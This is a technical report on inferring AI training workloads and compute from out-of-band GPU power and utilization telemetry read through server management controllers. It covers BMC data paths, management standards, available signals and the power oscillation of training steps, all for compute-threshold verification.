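# Inferring AI training workloads from out-of-band GPU power and utilization telemetry

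## Server management controllers and the question of what GPUs are running

A baseboard management controller (BMC) is a small computer on a server's circuit board that monitors and controls the rest of the machine independently of the main operating system. Data center staff use it to restart servers, update firmware and watch for overheating. In servers for artificial intelligence (AI), it can also report the power draw of the graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do nearly all of the arithmetic. Researchers in AI governance want to know whether an outsider could use such physical readings to tell if the GPUs are training a large AI model and how much computation the training uses. Some laws impose duties based on that amount, and regulators currently rely on developers' own figures for it.

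### One server and its controller

NVIDIA's *Using the Baseboard Management Controller (BMC)* describes the controller in the DGX H100, a server with eight GPUs. The BMC has its own network port. An administrator can enter its address in a browser and log in to see a dashboard with voltages, fan speeds, power supply status, and processor and memory temperatures. Another page lists each GPU's identifier, firmware versions and number of retired memory pages. From the same menu, the administrator can switch the server off, reset it, install firmware or open a remote console, which works like a screen and keyboard attached to the machine.

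Little of this is specific to AI. Cloudflare's *How we used OpenBMC to support AI inference on GPUs* (2023) lists much the same duties for the BMCs on most servers. The power data is what matters for monitoring. NVIDIA's *Redfish API* describes management software that uses Redfish, the standard web interface of a BMC, to collect power consumption and performance telemetry from DGX servers and to set power limits for their GPUs.

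The BMC is a separate computer from the main machine, or host. According to *LightsOut* (2026), a slide deck on BMC security, it has its own processor, memory, storage, operating system and user accounts. It runs on auxiliary power, so it starts before any of the host's software and keeps running after the host shuts down, stopping only when the mains supply is cut.

The BMC can report little about GPUs while the host is switched off. NVIDIA's *Analyzing Baseboard Management Controllers to Secure Data Center Infrastructure* notes that administrators can monitor hardware health on servers that are off. However, the GPUs of an H100 server sit on a separate baseboard, and according to Dell's *PowerEdge* support article of May 2026, Dell's controller by design does not list that baseboard while the server is off. This gap matters little for monitoring, because a GPU without power cannot compute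 anything.

BMC readings are more useful when the host is running but the observer has no account on it and cannot read its disks. The readings remain available because they do not pass through the host's operating system. GPU readings pass through an additional controller. *GPU Profile Use Cases*, from DMTF, the standards body behind Redfish, shows an accelerator management controller on the GPU baseboard that is subordinate to the enclosure's management controller.

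Engineers call readings that travel this way out-of-band, and readings from software running on the host in-band. Lenovo's *Management options* makes the same distinction. It lists the BMC, with its web page and Redfish interface, in one row, and NVIDIA's command-line tool, nvidia-smi, in another as in-band monitoring. nvidia-smi relies on NVML, NVIDIA's host-side library for reading GPU counters.

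*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) describes a program built to recognize training from nine in-band NVML readings: power, temperature, two clock speeds, memory in use, traffic into and out of the GPU, and two utilization figures. One of these, GPU utilization, is the share of time in which some program was running on the GPU, not the share of the chip's arithmetic capacity in use. How many of these readings also reach the BMC depends on the hardware. For the newer DGX B300, NVIDIA's *Redfish APIs Support* lists thermal, power and cooling sensors and the GPU power limit.

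### Why rules count training operations

An AI model is a large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, that a program combines with an input to produce an output. During training, the program runs data through the model and changes the weights slightly, many thousands of times. Inference means running the finished model, with its weights fixed, to answer questions or write code, and it can use the same GPUs as training.

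Training compute is usually measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each typically a single multiplication or addition. It is the total number of operations performed over the whole training process, not the speed at which a chip performs them. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, give the example of the A100, an older NVIDIA GPU with a peak speed of 312 trillion operations per second. Running at that speed for a week, it performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations. One chip would need about a thousand years to reach 10^25 operations at the same rate.

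Heim and Koessler give mostly practical reasons for basing rules on training compute. More compute tends to produce more capable models, which they argue pose greater risk. A developer can estimate the figure before training starts, and an outside party such as a cloud company can check it without learning trade secrets. Compute also rises with cost, so a high threshold spares small firms. They would use a threshold as a first filter to pick out models that deserve a closer look, not as a measure of danger, because some large models pose little risk, some small ones pose a lot, and better algorithms keep lowering the compute that a given capability requires.

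In October 2023, Executive Order 14110 set a US federal threshold of this kind by requiring developers to report training runs of more than 10^26 operations. The government rescinded the order in January 2025. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) estimates that a run of that size would occupy around 60,000 H100 GPUs for 90 days at 34% of their peak speed. That many GPUs would fill about 7,500 servers like the one above.

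The European Union's threshold, in force in 2026, is ten times lower. Under the EU AI Act, a general-purpose model is presumed to pose systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. Its provider must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, assess and mitigate the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. Under Heim and colleagues' assumptions, 750 eight-GPU servers could exceed this threshold in 90 days.

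Nobody independently measures whether a developer has crossed the compute threshold. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reviewed the European, American and British approaches and found that all of them relied on self-reported figures. None had a technical way to check that the figures were accurate or that a developer had disclosed every relevant run.

### Tenants and owners

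A BMC's usefulness for such a check depends on who controls it. Rahman and Tajdari distinguish two kinds of party that might want to hide training.

The first is a cloud tenant, who rents GPU time and is monitored by the provider. The tenant controls its own programs but not the hardware or the provider's software underneath. Cloud companies also rent out "bare metal" servers, where the tenant is responsible for all the software, as Heim and colleagues explain. In-band monitoring then needs the tenant's cooperation. The provider could still read the BMC, as long as it kept control of the BMC's network port and passwords. This is probably the setting where out-of-band readings are most useful, because the tenant is the party with a motive to hide something and doesn't control the BMC.

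In the second setting, an operator owns the machines, and an outside verifier, such as a regulator or another state, wants to check them. The operator runs all the software, decides what runs when, and owns the BMC, including the firmware that produces the readings and the network that carries them. Many AI developers are in this position because they run their own data centers. Heim and colleagues warn that a developer and a compute provider that are effectively the same entity have an incentive to collude, and suggest that regulators may need whistleblower schemes or direct inspections. Rahman and Tajdari's results apply to this setting only if some added hardware protection keeps the operator from altering the readings.

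Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, models the operator as what cryptographers call a covert adversary, a party that will break the rule if it gains by doing so, but only if it can still appear compliant. A monitor can deter such an operator without making cheating impossible, as long as detection is likely enough.

### What ran, how much, and whether it can be hidden

A threshold rule needs separate information about the kind of work that ran and the amount of compute it used, but monitoring proposals tend to conflate the two. Heim and colleagues call identifying the kind of work workload classification and measuring the amount compute accounting. In their example, a customer who holds a block of GPUs for some weeks could use the same total compute for one large training run, several small ones, or serving a finished model to the public. The total therefore gives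 only an upper limit on the size of any single run. Recognizing training, even with perfect accuracy, does not show that the run passed 10^25 operations.

A recital in the explanatory preamble of the EU AI Act counts fine-tuning and "synthetic data generation" toward a model's training compute, along with the main training run. To generate synthetic data, a developer runs an existing model and collects its output, so the GPUs are performing inference. A monitor that correctly sorted every hour of GPU time into training and inference could therefore still undercount the legal total. Heim and Koessler would avoid the problem by counting only the main run, partly because it is impractical to re-measure every later adjustment to a model.

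The third question is whether an evader can hide the kind or the amount of work. A tenant can reshape the work to look like something else, or split a run among several providers so that none of them sees the whole. Heim and colleagues compare splitting a run to "structuring" in finance, which means breaking up a large payment to stay under a reporting limit. They expect disguises to reduce efficiency, which is expensive at this scale. An operator who owns the BMC can also leave the work unchanged and falsify the readings. Falsifying them need not slow the GPUs, so evidence that disguise is expensive doesn't show that forgery is too.

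### Proposals to monitor compute

Shavit's early detailed design for verifying training runs used snapshots of model weights, not power readings. Firmware on each chip would occasionally save a snapshot of the weights in its memory, and the developer would keep a record of the training process. Inspectors would then check, for a sample of chips, that the recorded process produced the saved weights. Governments would also track chip sales so that nobody could build up an uncounted stock.

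Heim and colleagues assigned the task to cloud companies, using data that these companies largely have already: the hardware a customer has rented and for how long, the power it draws, the traffic between servers and, at some providers, the utilization of each chip. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) addresses the harder problem of how states can check each other. It describes six largely independent layers of verification, from security features inside chips to interviews with staff. In one layer, verifiers use sensors outside the chips, such as power meters, to estimate a data center's total compute, then compare it with the total work the operator has declared. This layer still needs much research, including a way to predict how much power a given workload should draw.

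The United Nations advisory brief *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) calls computing power one of the most promising places to verify what frontier developers do. Cankaya's *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, a working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, sketches a system that rival states could retrofit to their existing hardware.

Much of the appeal of power, temperature and utilization readings is that they reflect the effects of a computation without exposing the weights, training data or code, which developers and governments most want to protect. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) says countries will probably resist verification because of concerns about intellectual property and competitive advantage, and that hardware-based monitoring might help, though it is unproven at scale. *The Closing Window* (2026) argues that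 if states cannot trust chip monitoring, they may have to open all their workloads to each other, or power down their chips and let a rival's inspectors confirm it, which would end the economic benefits of inference. Another advantage of power is that a verifier can measure it with its own equipment. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, did so with a coil that senses the current flowing to a GPU.

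The privacy argument has limits, however. Rahman and Tajdari cite 2022 work in which Maia and colleagues recovered the structure of a neural network from the magnetic field around a GPU's power cable. How much a physical signal reveals depends on how finely someone samples it, and one reading per second is far coarser than the sampling in that work. A login to the BMC can give access to more than sensor readings, because the same controller offers a remote console, firmware updates and the power switch. An outside verifier would therefore need an account that can only read sensors. Redfish on the DGX B300 lets an administrator set privileges and roles for each user.

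Hardly anyone has proposed collecting power data through the BMC, and none of the 20 governance mechanisms in Ansari's survey is built around it. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) seems to be the only proposal that names it. The paper describes a "guarantee processor", a small auditable chip that checks an AI accelerator's use against agreed rules. Rather than trust the existing BMC, the design could replace it with this chip, though the chip could also take the place of other components, such as the network controller. Some newer servers make the swap easier by carrying their management hardware on a plug-in module, which already has access to the board's power readings. Petrie and Aarne also note that the module is not on the main path along which data reaches the GPUs, so an attacker may find its readings easier to fake.

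## How GPU readings reach the management controller

In May 2025, an NVIDIA engineer added a GPU power sensor to OpenBMC, open-source software for BMCs. He tested it on a GB200, a server that combines NVIDIA's own CPUs with its Blackwell GPUs. The test output in OpenBMC's change log shows one GPU drawing 27.181 watts. That GPU was almost certainly idle, since a configuration file that Google hosts for the same product lists a maximum operating value of 1,020 watts.

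That number started at a sensor on the GPU's board, then passed through the GPU's firmware and over a management bus before it appeared in Redfish. This route affects how old a reading is when an observer receives it and which other signals are available with it.

### One power reading from sensor to network

A common way to measure power is to pass the supply current through a resistor of known value and measure the voltage drop across it. Dividing the drop by the resistance gives the current, and multiplying the current by the supply voltage gives the power. For example, a drop of 15 millivolts across a half-milliohm resistor means a current of 30 amperes, which at 12 volts is 360 watts.

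The GPU's firmware collects these measurements, sometimes averages them, and stores the result as a whole number. In the OpenBMC output, the power sensor's maximum value is 4,294,967.295 watts, or 2^32 − 1 milliwatts, so the GPU evidently sends power as a 32-bit count of milliwatts. By the same reasoning, it sends cumulative energy as a 64-bit count of millijoules.

The reading often leaves the GPU on a pair of wires reserved for management, one carrying a clock signal and the other data. I2C is the basic design for this kind of two-wire bus. SMBus is a stricter version of I2C for managing computers, and I3C is a faster successor to I2C. All three are cheap and simple but much slower than PCIe, the main link between a GPU and its host.

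Several devices share the bus, so each message needs an address, which the Management Component Transport Protocol (MCTP) supplies. Blocker, Bodner and colleagues describe the procedure in *OCP GPU & Accelerator Management Interfaces*, a draft standard for the Open Compute Project (OCP), an industry group that shares data center hardware designs. After power-on, the BMC discovers the devices and assigns each an identifier. Every packet then carries its sender's and recipient's identifiers, flags that mark the first and last packets of a message, and a sequence number. Discovery typically finishes before the host's operating system starts.

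MCTP only delivers messages, and the same message can travel over different physical links, including I2C, SMBus, I3C, USB and PCIe (DMTF, 2025). A reading that travels over PCIe can still be out-of-band in the sense used here, as long as no software on the host handles it.

The standard format for the reading inside an MCTP message is the Platform Level Data Model (PLDM). A device that follows PLDM supplies a short record for each sensor, with the sensor's number, its unit and the part it belongs to. In one of Blocker and colleagues' examples, sensor 10 measures temperature in degrees Celsius and belongs to GPU 1, while sensor 20 measures the temperature of a link between GPUs. The BMC can interpret both without manufacturer-specific code. DMTF's *MCTP and PLDM Enhacements for OCP Use Cases* describes the two protocols as communication "inside the box", which distinguishes them from Redfish,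 the interface to the outside.

AMD's *Alveo Card Out-of-Band Management Specification for Server BMC* covers a family of accelerator cards on the market that send PLDM over MCTP over SMBus. NVIDIA's GB200 GPUs also use MCTP, but they don't use PLDM for sensor readings. According to OpenBMC's log for April 2025, the BMC reads the GPU's temperature through vendor-defined messages, which are MCTP messages whose contents the manufacturer chooses. The OCP draft allows such messages and specifies their outer layout, with a manufacturer number, a message type and a tag that matches each reply to its request. It leaves the rest to the vendor. Blocker and colleagues regard a vendor-specific path as unavoidable because manufacturers will always have some readings that PLDM does not yet cover.

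NVIDIA also has an older interface, the SMBus Post-Box Interface (SMBPBI). The controller writes a command code into a register on the GPU, the GPU's firmware carries out the command and puts the result in another register, and the controller reads it. AMI's *NVIDIA® GPGPU Accelerator Pack* (2024), a product sheet from a large supplier of BMC firmware, lists SMBPBI over I2C and PCIe, as well as MCTP over PCIe. BMC firmware therefore has to support several ways of getting the same reading.

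On a board with several GPUs, the readings usually go next to the accelerator management controller, which NVIDIA and AMI call the HMC. The server's BMC then fetches them from the HMC through Redfish, over a network connection inside the machine. Blocker and colleagues add a second, direct connection over I2C or I3C for urgent readings such as power and temperature, because the BMC needs those to control the fans. AMI also supports servers without a separate HMC. In the OpenBMC test, the program that queries the GPU ran on the BMC, so the reading did not pass through a separate HMC.

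Finally, an outside program gets the reading from the BMC with an ordinary web request, whose address names the server, the GPU and the sensor. The reply is a short block of text containing the value, its unit, the range the sensor can report and a status such as "OK". In the OpenBMC test, the reply didn't include the time of measurement or a margin of error.

A program can collect many readings without requesting each one separately. On the H100, NVIDIA's power management software fetches a single report that covers all eight GPUs, both processors and the memory. The DGX B200, a later eight-GPU server, has a similar report for its GPU tray, but it returns its list of general platform sensors 75 entries at a time, according to NVIDIA's guide. For the GB200, NVIDIA's cluster software can also subscribe to a BMC, which then sends readings automatically.

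### What the OCP draft requires

Engineers from NVIDIA, Microsoft and Google wrote version 0.5 of the OCP document because each new GPU design had its own management interface, and cloud companies had to write new software for each one. The document sets minimum requirements that buyers can rely on any manufacturer following it to meet.

The minimum list of sensors covers temperature, power, total power for the card, voltage regulators (the circuits that step the supply down to the low voltage the chip needs) and health. Each is mandatory only if the hardware includes it. The list does not include utilization, clock speeds, memory use or traffic between GPUs. The only power control that every accelerator card must offer is a cap.

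The draft also specifies how often a BMC must be able to read each type of data. It must be able to read sensors, such as those for temperature and power, every second. For counters, which operators are expected to use for tuning performance, the table gives only "seconds", in quotation marks, and describes the protocol for reading them as a future direction.

A first full version of the specification followed version 0.5. NVIDIA code that Aghera (2025) contributed to OpenBMC in April 2025 already refers to sections of a "v1 spec". Version 0.5 listed one of its supporting standards, a PLDM model for accelerators, as work in progress. DMTF's *PLDM Accelerator Modeling* has since reached version 1.0.1.

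The next revision, Leung's draft *GPU Accelerator Mgmt Interfaces Spec v1.1*, was still under review in April 2026. It moves counters into the same one-second row as temperature and power. It also relaxes the rules for multi-GPU boards, which would have to offer Redfish but could omit MCTP. One reviewer wanted evidence that the MCTP connection performs better than Redfish before the document recommended both. Another objected that a row giving only examples of sensors was useless as a performance target. A proposed rewording would require one-second polling only for temperature and power, which would remove the new requirement for counters.

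The sensor table in Leung's draft keeps the same entries for temperature, power and voltage regulators. A verifier who relies only on what the OCP documents guarantee should therefore plan for power and temperature readings about once a second, and treat anything more as product-specific.

### Signals that current servers publish

NVIDIA's products publish far more than the minimum, especially the newer ones. For the H100 and H200, the fields that NVIDIA's power management software reads include each GPU's average power and power limit. They also include cumulative energy for the processors and memory, but not for the GPUs. From the B200 onward, the software can read each GPU's instantaneous power, cumulative energy, temperature and power limit.

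The GB200 has by far the longest documented list of metrics. The manual for Mission Control, NVIDIA's cluster software, names dozens that are available through Redfish for each GPU, including several that measure how busy different parts of the chip are. Some of these cover the tensor cores, which perform the matrix multiplications central to both training and inference. Others cover arithmetic at different levels of precision, memory use, and traffic over PCIe and NVLink, NVIDIA's fast connection between GPUs.

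The manual warns that the list is only an indication, since metrics change with the hardware and especially with the firmware. An operator who updates the firmware could therefore add or remove signals that a verifier depends on, without meaning to hide anything. Many of the listed metrics also have no description beyond their names.

The GB200's controller refreshes these signals at different rates depending on their priority. NVIDIA's program for reading GPUs, whose code Google hosts, polls "priority" sensors every 150 milliseconds. Google's example configuration for the GB200 gives priority to power, energy and temperature, but not to voltage, memory use, NVLink bandwidth or the performance metrics. The program's documentation gives a polling interval of 1,000 milliseconds for performance metrics. However, Iwaneczko's code change, *Reverted sensor management by removing GPM sensors and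 updating logic*, puts them in a round-robin queue, where the program reads the sensors in turn, so they have no fixed interval and the delay grows with the length of the queue. It is unclear whether the documentation or the code change reflects the later version.

The table below combines these sources. Its update periods describe how often the GB200's controller polls the GPU, not how often the GPU produces a new value.

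| Signal | Meaning | Update period | Out-of-band availability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power | Watts the GPU draws | 150 ms | H100 and H200 (average); B200, GB200 and B300 (instantaneous) |
| Cumulative energy | Running total of joules used | 150 ms | B200, GB200, B300 |
| Temperature | Degrees Celsius at the chip | 150 ms | B200, GB200, B300 |
| Power limit | Most power the GPU may draw | No fixed period found | H100 and later |
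| Engine activity | Share of time the GPU had work running | About 1 s, or round-robin | GB200 |
| SM activity | Share of the GPU's processing blocks with work assigned, averaged over time | About 1 s, or round-robin | GB200 |
| Tensor-core activity | Share of time the matrix circuits were working | About 1 s, or round-robin | GB200 |
| FP16, FP32 and FP64 activity | Use of the arithmetic units for 16-, 32- and 64-bit numbers | About 1 s, or round-robin | GB200 |
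| Clock speed | Operating frequency of the GPU and its memory | No fixed period found | GB200 |
| Memory | Share of capacity and of bandwidth in use | No fixed period found | GB200 |
| Link traffic | Data moving over NVLink and PCIe | No fixed period found | GB200 |
| Throttling time | Time spent slowed by power or heat limits | No fixed period found | GB200 |

The previous section left open how many of the nine in-band readings in Rahman and Tajdari's training detector also reach the BMC. All nine appear to have a counterpart in the GB200 list. In principle, a similar detector could therefore run on a GB200 without any access to the host. On an H100, the documented power management fields would give it little more than power.

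Other manufacturers' documents describe less. *GET*, a reference page for Lenovo's BMC, lists a power reading for each GPU, but only for NVIDIA GPUs in servers with AMD processors. HPE's iLO 5 and iLO 6 controllers provide Redfish's telemetry service only on Intel-based servers, excluding a few smaller models. That service bundles readings into reports, so servers without it may still have individual GPU sensors.

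AMD's *List of Available Metrics* for its data center GPUs includes package power, temperature at the hottest point of the chip, memory and PCIe bandwidth, and how busy the GPU is. The GPUs therefore measure these quantities, but the list describes a software exporter that runs on the host, so it does not establish which ones a BMC can obtain.

A verifier covering a mixed fleet of servers therefore can't count on much telemetry beyond power readings, and even the kind of power reading may vary between servers.

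### Why 100% utilization can mean little arithmetic

GPU utilization is the best-known measure of how busy a GPU is, but it is easy to misread. *DCGM Metrics*, part of the documentation for the cluster setup toolkit Omnia, defines a GPU as in use if even one kernel (a program that runs on the GPU) is running, however small the kernel is.

An H100 has 132 processing blocks, called streaming multiprocessors (SMs). If a small kernel runs without pause on just one SM, GPU utilization is 100% because a kernel is always running, even though the other 131 SMs are idle. SM activity, which averages over all the SMs, is below 1%.

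A kernel can also occupy every block while doing little arithmetic. When a language model writes a reply for a single user, the GPU reads nearly all of the model's weights from memory for each new word or part of a word, but performs only a few operations on each weight. The arithmetic units therefore spend most of their time waiting for data. SM activity stays high because every block has work assigned to it, while tensor-core activity stays low. Similarly, a training kernel that is waiting for results from other GPUs still counts as running.

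GPU utilization is useful for detecting idle GPUs but is a poor measure of how much a GPU is computing. Multiplying it by the chip's peak speed gives an upper limit on the operations performed, which may be many times the actual number. Tensor-core activity is much closer to the quantity used in compute thresholds, although the number of operations it represents also depends on arithmetic precision and clock speed.

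The GB200's Redfish list has no GPU metric named simply "GPU utilization". The closest seem to be an engine activity percentage and a running total of the time in which the GPU had a program loaded and active. The list has separate entries for "SM utilization", "SM activity" and "SM occupancy". In NVIDIA's host-side tools, SM occupancy means how full each SM is with waiting or running threads. Anyone comparing these figures with in-band data would first need to check that similar names refer to the same quantity.

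### How accurate and how fresh the readings are

The OpenBMC reading of 27.181 watts has three decimal places because the GPU sends power in whole milliwatts. The error in the reading can be much larger than a milliwatt. For example, if the sensor's resistor is 3% off its stated value, the reading will be off by about 3%.

NVIDIA's documents differ on whether the reported power is averaged. On the H100, the Redfish field is an average, but the documentation doesn't give the averaging period. An average over a tenth of a second would follow most changes in a workload, whereas one over several seconds would flatten them. On newer servers, the field is the "current instantaneous" power. Google's configuration for the GB200 is consistent with this, since it sets the averaging interval to 0, which presumably turns averaging off.

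Even an instantaneous reading updates only at intervals. Yang and colleagues (2024) found that the power readings NVIDIA GPUs give to software on the host update roughly every 100 milliseconds. If the BMC receives its value from the same place in the firmware, polling faster than that would only repeat the same number.

The delays along the route add up. If the GPU updates a value every 100 milliseconds, the controller polls it every 150 milliseconds and an outside program collects it once a second, the value can be about 0.25 seconds old when it reaches the program and 1.25 seconds old just before the next one replaces it, not counting any extra step between the GPU baseboard and the BMC. The reply in the OpenBMC test did not include the time of measurement, so the program could record only when it received the value.

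A slow bus shared by many devices makes this worse. Basic SMBus runs at 100,000 clock cycles a second and needs nine cycles per byte, so it carries about 11,000 bytes a second. In the OCP message layout, a request for one reading and its reply total roughly 40 bytes, which would occupy the bus for 3.6 milliseconds. Ten readings from each of eight GPUs would take about 0.3 seconds, even if every GPU replied immediately. Using a faster bus or combining readings shortens this a great deal. The GB200 configuration requests the main performance metrics as a group, with 21 flags set in a single field, apparently one for each metric. AMI advertises support for up to 255 GPUs on one platform, and at that scale the BMC could hardly collect every signal each second over a single basic SMBus.

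These delays hardly affect measurements of total energy, because the GPU keeps the running total itself. An observer can read the energy counter twice and divide the difference by the time between readings to get the average power. If the counter rises by 7,000 joules in ten seconds, the GPU has averaged 700 watts, including any brief peaks that a series of power readings would have missed. A timing error of 150 milliseconds changes that result by 1.5%, but over an hour the same error changes the average by only 0.004%. A badly calibrated sensor that always reads 3% too high makes the energy total 3% too high, however long the interval.

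The accuracy of the performance counters is harder to judge because NVIDIA's GB200 manual lists the names of the Redfish metrics without update periods or margins of error. *Leveraging NVML GPM for NVIDIA GPU Monitoring* (Wassermann, Dollenbacher and colleagues, 2026) checked NVIDIA's in-band performance metrics against Nsight Compute, NVIDIA's detailed tool for analyzing individual kernels. NVIDIA's BMC code also labels the Redfish metrics GPM, for GPU performance monitoring, so they probably draw on the same counters. If so, the in-band check would also be evidence of how accurate the out-of-band values are, but it would not cover errors or delays that arise between the GPU and the BMC.

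Timing is probably the larger problem for recognizing training. A large run repeats its training step about once a second across thousands of GPUs. Each BMC polls on its own schedule, and its readings can be up to a second old, which can blur or distort a pattern that repeats that quickly.

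## The power pattern of a training run

A GPU draws more power in some parts of a training step than in others. In a large run, thousands of GPUs go through these parts together, so the whole data center's power draw rises and falls with every step. Power draw also varies during inference, but usually without a regular pattern synchronized across GPUs.

### The four phases of a training step

Each training step starts with the forward pass, in which each GPU runs its share of the data through the model and the program measures how far the output is from the correct answer. Almost all of this work is matrix multiplication, which keeps the tensor cores busy and pushes the GPU's power draw toward its thermal design power (TDP), the rated maximum for sustained use. The TDP of an H100 is 700 watts. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (Vercellino, Willard and colleagues, 2026)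 reports that an idle H100 drew 72.5 watts, about a tenth of its TDP.

The backward pass then calculates gradients, which show how each weight should change to reduce the error. *LLM-PowerTrace* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2026) reports that a typical layer needs one matrix multiplication in the forward pass and two in the backward pass. In the paper's power recordings, the forward pass was a short stretch of high power, and the backward pass was longer and more variable.

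Each GPU has computed gradients from only its own share of the data, so the GPUs next have to combine them. They usually do this with an all-reduce, a network operation that sums or averages the gradients and gives every GPU the same result. The tensor cores have little to do while they wait for the network, so power falls. Choukse, Warrier and colleagues (2025) report in *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* that a GPU can drop from near its TDP during computation to near its idle power during this exchange.

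The depth of the drop depends partly on the software, which can send the gradients of some layers while it is still calculating those of others. Even so, Choukse and colleagues say that most training jobs that split data across GPUs have a significant synchronization at the end of each step.

The last phase is the optimizer update, which inference doesn't have. The program uses the combined gradients to change the weights. For each weight, the GPU reads a few numbers from memory, does a little arithmetic and writes the results back. Memory speed limits how fast this goes, so the arithmetic units are mostly idle. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, sampled the current into an H200 GPU ten million times a second and saw the update as a brief, deep dip in power.

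Many programs run several forward and backward passes before each exchange and update, a technique called gradient accumulation. This makes the step longer and adds smaller, faster ripples within it.

### The two phases of inference

When a language model answers a request, it first reads the whole prompt at once. This phase, called prefill, consists of large matrix multiplications and draws a lot of power. The model then generates its reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. In this phase, called decode, the GPU draws less power because it mostly waits for data from memory.

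In *POLCA*, an early study from Microsoft's Azure cloud, Patel, Choukse and colleagues (2023) recorded both phases on a server with eight A100 GPUs. Power spiked at the start of every request, often above the TDP and generally for less than a second. It was then lower and steadier for a longer period while the model wrote its reply.

Regular alternation between high and low power is therefore better evidence of training than a single alternation, which does not prove it. Each training step involves roughly the same amount of work, whereas inference prompts arrive at irregular times and replies vary in length. Inference servers also commonly use continuous batching, adding new requests and removing finished ones after every token, so many requests at different stages overlap on the same GPU. Patel and colleagues found that power spikes on servers handling different requests occurred at different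 times, and expected them to largely even out across a cluster.

### Why thousands of GPUs produce one oscillation

In the usual form of large-scale training, no GPU can start the next step until all of them have finished exchanging gradients. GPUs that finish early wait for the slowest one, so power use rises and falls together across the whole cluster without anyone coordinating it.

When GPUs' power swings happen together, they add up in full. If 10,000 GPUs each vary by 200 watts in step, their total power varies by 2 megawatts. If they varied at random times, most of the swings would cancel, and the total would typically vary by about 200 watts times the square root of 10,000, or 20 kilowatts, which is a hundredth as much.

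Published estimates for the largest runs are much higher. *EasyRider* (2026) calculates that a job on 50,000 GPUs might draw 35 megawatts while computing and 7 megawatts while communicating. *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* (2026) gives a swing of 66.7 megawatts for 100,000 H100s. Both papers assume that every GPU drops most of the way to idle, so their figures are probably near the upper end for runs of those sizes.

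The oscillation can be large enough to appear on the public grid. *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?* (2026), a review of electrical models, describes a year of recordings by the utility Dominion that contained a data center cycle of about 0.40 hertz (Hz), or one cycle every 2.5 seconds, which first looked like a grid stability fault. The review also notes that power supplies keep a facility's load from changing in less than roughly 50 milliseconds, which is too short a delay to hide a cycle of a second or more.

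### Ko and Zhu's model

Ko and Zhu (2025), in *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads*, turned this pattern into a simple mathematical model for grid engineers. It treats each step as a high-power computing phase followed by a low-power synchronization phase. The length of a step is

T = 1 / (f₀ × (1 + ξ))

where f₀ is the run's cadence, the number of steps per second, and ξ is a random variation with a standard deviation of 0.1. Each run has a fixed cadence somewhere between 0.5 and 1.5 Hz. Computing fills 55% to 80% of each step, and power drops by about 30% on average during the rest. For example, an H100 with a cadence of 1 Hz might draw 700 watts for 0.7 seconds and 490 watts for the remaining 0.3 seconds.

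The share of time spent computing affects how strong the cadence looks in a recording. For a square wave, the amplitude of the sine component at the cadence is

A = (2/π) × D × sin(πr)

where D is the size of the drop and r is the share of the step spent computing. With a 30% drop, A is about 19% of the computing power when r is 0.55, but only 11% when r is 0.8. A run with shorter pauses therefore has a weaker signal, even if power falls equally far in each pause.

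Ko and Zhu also model fine-tuning, the shorter training that adapts a finished model to a task. In their model, the cadence is 0.3 to 0.7 Hz, computing fills 70% to 90% of the step, and power drops by 80%. They apply these figures only to early fine-tuning and say that power later stays high with little fluctuation because the learning rate is lower. That explanation is doubtful, since the learning rate changes the size of each weight update, not the amount of arithmetic.

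These values come from published studies and grid reports, because Ko and Zhu had no measurements from the newest data centers. Other sources suggest a wider range of cadences. Choukse and colleagues report swings that repeat from once a second or faster to once every tens of seconds, depending on the size of the job. *Forced Oscillations in Power Systems Induced by Data Centers Hosting AI Workloads* (2026) gives 0.05 to 1 Hz, and Dominion's 0.40 Hz cycle also falls below Ko and Zhu's range for large training runs. The 30% drop is also much smaller than the 80% in *EasyRider*. Differences in how well each program overlaps communication with computing could explain much of this gap. Ko and Zhu's figures are best taken as a typical case, and a monitor that searched only between 0.5 and 1.5 Hz could miss some training runs.

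The cadence of a real run also drifts. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) includes this drift in its model, citing evidence that overheating GPUs, busy processors and congested networks can slow training by tens of percent for tens of seconds to hours. Because all the GPUs wait for the slowest one, a single faulty part can change the cadence of the whole cluster.

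### One GPU training alone

The pattern nearly disappears when a single GPU trains alone. Kimpson and colleagues measured an A100 that drew about 370 watts while training a small language model, and the cadence changed that draw by only about 0.4%. The chip never had to wait to exchange gradients with other GPUs. Their program also ran several forward and backward passes before each update, so the optimizer took up little of the time.

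The dip that Gargiulo and Kulp recorded shows that training on one GPU can still produce a detectable signal. However, their sensor sampled about a million times faster than the GPU refreshes its own power reading, and they arranged every recording to include at least one full training update.

The signal is weak because the GPU is training alone, not because only one GPU is being measured. A GPU in a large run stops to synchronize with the others, so its own power sensor should register the deep swing. A BMC that reads only the eight GPUs in its server can therefore, in principle, detect the rhythm of a run that covers thousands of servers.

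### Power levels in measured runs

In *Empirical Measurements of AI Training Power Demand on a GPU-Accelerated Node*, Latif, Newkirk and colleagues (2024) measured the power draw of an entire server with eight H100s at Brookhaven National Laboratory. They trained the ResNet image classifier twice, with 512 and then 4,096 images per step, and fine-tuned the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 language model to answer questions about pictures. For comparison, they also ran programs that load the hardware as heavily as possible.

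| Work on the server | Median power | Average GPU utilization |
|---|---|---|
| None (idle) | 1.86 kW | not given |
| ResNet, 512 images per step | 4.68 kW | 36% |
| ResNet, 4,096 images per step | 6.26 kW | 77% |
| Llama 2 13B | 7.92 kW | 93% |
| GPU stress test | 7.97 kW | 100% |
| GPU and processor stress test | 8.43 kW | 100% |

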